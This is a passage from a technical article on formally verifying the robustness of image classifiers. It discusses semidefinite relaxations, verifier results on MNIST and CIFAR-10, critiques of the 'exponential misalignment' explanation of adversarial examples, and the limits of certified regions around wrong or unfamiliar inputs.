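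Other relaxations track products between neurons. A ReLU's output h satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0, where z is its pre-activation. A semidefinite relaxation has a variable for every product of two activations and one large constraint that keeps these variables consistent. For an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, that means more than 800,000 products. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep only the few that seem to matter most, at most 32 per hidden layer in their standard setting. If q stands for the product x·h, with x ≥ l and h ≤ m, then (x − l)·(m − h) ≥ 0, which becomes a linear inequality when q replaces x·h. A further constraint requires q² to be no larger than the product of the variables that stand for x² and h².

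On such a network with a budget of 0.1, the triangles certified 12.3% of the images and the selected products certified 52.3%, in about 19 seconds per image. The full semidefinite relaxation certified 86.2%, close to the 90% limit set by attacks, but took five and a half hours per image. Maleki and colleagues reduced the time to 45 minutes, mostly by trying the faster methods first for each rival class. This network was trained using a semidefinite bound, so the relaxation may work unusually well on it.

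### What verifiers can prove now

The next table gives the share of test images for which a verifier proved that the prediction stays correct under every change within the budget. The upper limit is the share of images with no known error or counterexample. The rows with weight counts come from Maleki and colleagues, and the others come from *Clip-and-Verify*, which used different test images.

| Network | Budget per pixel | Proved | Upper limit |
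|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial training | 0.3 | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 166,406 weights, certified training | 0.3 | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, adversarial training | 2/255 | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 416,506 weights, certified training | 2/255 | 39.5% | 39.5% |

Verifiers have nearly closed the gap between the share of inputs proved robust and its upper limit on some of these networks, but not on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Splitting alone proved 47.0% of inputs robust there. BICCOS's cutting planes raised this to 51.0%, and clipping added another 0.5 points, leaving the result 13.5 points below the upper limit.

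On networks with certified training, Maleki and colleagues' method scored from 0.3 points below α,β-CROWN to 2.7 points above it. But they ran α,β-CROWN on an old graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory and allowed it two minutes per property. With better hardware or more time, α,β-CROWN might have outscored their method. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2025.

Even on small networks, verification times out more often as depth and the perturbation budget increase. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on MNIST networks from VNN-COMP with 256 neurons per layer. With a budget of 0.05, it timed out on 2% of the images for the two-layer network, 20% for the four-layer network and 28% for the six-layer network. Reducing the budget to 0.03 lowered the six-layer network's timeout rate to 15%.

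Verifiers also handle networks with nonlinearities other than ReLU. *Clip-and-Verify* raised the share of properties proved on a vision transformer with 76,000 parameters from 59% to 61% and halved the average time. A standard vision transformer for photographs has about 86 million parameters.

### When the network is the obstacle

Afzal and colleagues also tested three CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.03. The verifier found counterexamples for 93% of the 2,404 images, proved 1.5% robust and timed out on the rest. A perfect verifier could have certified at most another 6%. Only a different network would allow a region of that size around the images with counterexamples.

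In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation for why adversarial examples are so close to the original images. For each class, they consider the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. If this set spreads through nearly the whole input space, every image of another class must lie near it. They call the difference between these huge sets and the sets of images people would assign to the same classes "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

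To sample the set for a class, they start from random noise and change the pixels to raise the network's confidence until it passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. Their main measure is

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

with one variance for each principal direction. It equals 1 if the samples lie along a line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction of a CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary network that is 95% accurate, it is about 3,060. For the real photographs in a class, it is about 10. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives a similar result. Its sets fill more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, whether the text is "a photo of a bedroom" or a meaningless string of letters.

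If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. The most robust networks withstand strong attacks of size 8/255 on about 70% of the test images, but the measured dimension of their sets is still about 250. Most samples look like noise, though in the most robust networks some samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions look like a horse, a dog or a deer.

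This evidence does not show that high dimension causes the adversarial examples. The sampling starts from noise, which varies equally in every direction. If a small change is enough to reach 90% confidence, the samples still resemble noise, and the measured dimension automatically stays near 3,072. The reported link between a high dimension and a short distance from noise may therefore come partly from the method. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it uses only real photographs for the human side. A person would still recognise a cat under faint static of any pattern, so the set of images people call cats also extends in all 3,072 directions.

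Salvatore and colleagues support their argument with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. But changing every colour value in an image by 8/255 moves it a squared distance of only 3. In this model, sets with more dimensions are closer to a random image, but not close enough to explain adversarial examples of that size.

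### Radius and volume in 3,072 dimensions

A small difference in radius produces an even larger difference in volume for a colour image with 3,072 input values than for an MNIST digit. Shrinking a box, ball or polyhedron towards the input by some factor multiplies its volume by that factor to the power of 3,072.

| Loss of radius | Share of the volume left |
|---|---|
| 0.023% | one half |
| 0.1% | 5% |
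| 1% | 4 × 10^−14 |
| one third | 10^−541 |
| one half | 10^−925 |

Certifying two thirds of the true radius is a good result by the standards of Salman and colleagues' experiment, but it covers almost none of the volume. If one method's regions are described as "10^20 times larger" than another's, they may extend only 1.5% further.

A region can also fill nearly all of a box and still have a small certified radius. Suppose each of 3,072 coordinates ranges from −1 to 1, and the prediction changes wherever their sum is 160 or more. For a random point in the box, the sum has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 32, so the safe polyhedron, where the sum is below 160, fills about 99.99997% of the box. But an attacker starting from the centre can reach 160 by raising every coordinate by about 0.052, so the largest safe cube around the centre is only about a twentieth as wide as the box.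 A network can therefore withstand random noise far stronger than the change an attacker needs.

### Regions around wrong predictions

The size of a certified region is a poor guide to whether the prediction inside it is correct. PARADE's regions contain up to 10^573 images in the median case, and the network provably misclassifies them all. But on ordinary test images, a certificate is some evidence that the prediction is correct. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues compared certified and uncertified predictions on ten classes of German traffic signs. In a typical case, requiring a small certified radius lowered the share of images with wrong predictions from about 8% to 2%, and the share with correct predictions from about 90% to 80%. About one in forty certified predictions was still wrong.

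This filter works because a classifier's mistakes often lie near its decision boundary, but it works less well on images unlike the training data. Franco and colleagues measured how often a correctly classified image has a larger certified radius than a misclassified one. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network, the figure was 86% on the original images. It fell to 69% when they rotated the images by up to 30 degrees and to 51% when they shrank them by random amounts. At 51%, a user can learn almost nothing from the certified radius about whether the prediction is right.

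### Regions far from the training data

A ReLU network can have its largest certified regions where there was no training data. Scaling up an input moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The network has only finitely many linear regions, so the input eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, every margin is an affine function of the distance travelled. Franco and colleagues use this to prove that, for almost every direction, the prediction eventually settles on one class and its margins keep growing. A verifier can then certify the input, as long as the perturbation budget fits inside the linear region.

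In the toy network, both neurons are on at (100, 0), and B wins by 198. The inputs where class A wins all have x1 below 1, so the true l∞ radius is 99. Croce and colleagues' theorem, which uses only one linear region, certifies a radius of 50. At (1,000, 0), the true radius is 999 and the certified radius is 500. If all the training data had coordinates between −2 and 2, neither input would resemble the training data.

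Franco and colleagues acknowledge that pixel values are limited, so an image can't move arbitrarily far away. They therefore tested whether verifiers certify unfamiliar images in practice, using a network trained on all 43 classes of traffic signs. If certificates could identify unfamiliar images, signs would usually have larger certified radii than photographs of animals and vehicles. With several kinds of robust training, the sign had the larger radius in only 55% to 60% of comparisons.

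With outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated pictures, the figure fell to 19%, so the unrelated photographs usually had the larger certified regions. Other detectors, which use the network's confidence or internal activations, separated the two groups almost perfectly on the same network. A certificate doesn't depend on confidence, because it only requires the margin to stay positive, however small it is. Training a network to give unfamiliar pictures nearly equal scores may also make those scores change very slowly, so even a tiny margin can stay positive under a large change to the image.

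### Regions that cross a real boundary

A region can also be too large because the true class changes inside it. Afzal and colleagues examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found on MNIST. In one, a 0 had been changed into an image that the network classified as a 6 and that did look like a 6. They call this a false positive because the network's new answer is reasonable. If the network had answered 0 throughout the box, a verifier could have certified the whole box as 0, including the image that looks like a 6.

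To estimate how common this is, they asked nine other classifiers to label each counterexample and accepted any label that at least three of them chose. They also checked the results by eye for one MNIST network with a budget of 0.03. Of its 695 counterexamples, 79 (11.4%) were reasonable. (They report 12.86%, which does not match their counts.) The nine classifiers missed 44 of these and wrongly accepted 13 others. For a CIFAR-10 network, the share was 5.7%.

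Afzal and colleagues then changed the claim to be verified. The nine classifiers listed the acceptable labels for the original image, and the network had to choose one of those labels at every point in the box. This raised the number of images proved robust from 294 to 307, and only 3.2% of the remaining counterexamples were reasonable by their own judgement. The new claim depends on the quality of the list of labels, which comes from neural networks that may share the same mistakes.

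When classes overlap, no classifier can be both correct and robust on every input, even with a perfect verifier. Suppose two equally common classes produce a single measurement with a standard deviation of 0.5, one centred on −1 and the other on 1. The best classifier looks only at the sign and is wrong 2.3% of the time. This is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a given distribution of data. If an attacker may change the measurement by up to 0.5, a prediction is robust only when the measurement is more than 0.5 from zero. Only 84.1% of measurements are then both correctly classified and robust, and no other classifier achieves more. Inputs near zero may belong to either class, so a region that covers them will include some inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

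### Constancy and correctness

None of these cases makes a certificate false, because the margin condition does not depend on the true class. To conclude that the prediction is correct throughout the region, a user also needs to know that it is correct at one point in the region and that the true class is the same everywhere in the region.

Labels show which predictions on a test set are correct, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly. A new input in use has no label. Franco and colleagues recommend combining certificates with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. The detector can reject some inputs on which the prediction is likely to be wrong, but it can't prove that the predictions on the rest are right.

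Whether the true class stays the same throughout a region depends on the region, not on the network. It almost certainly stays the same when each colour value in a photograph changes by at most 2/255. It sometimes changes on MNIST with a budget of 0.03, as Afzal and colleagues' example of a 0 that turned into a 6 shows. Nobody could reasonably assume that it stays the same across a half-space of images or an unbounded polyhedron. Certifying a larger region proves more about the classifier, but one answer is less likely to be right for every input inside.
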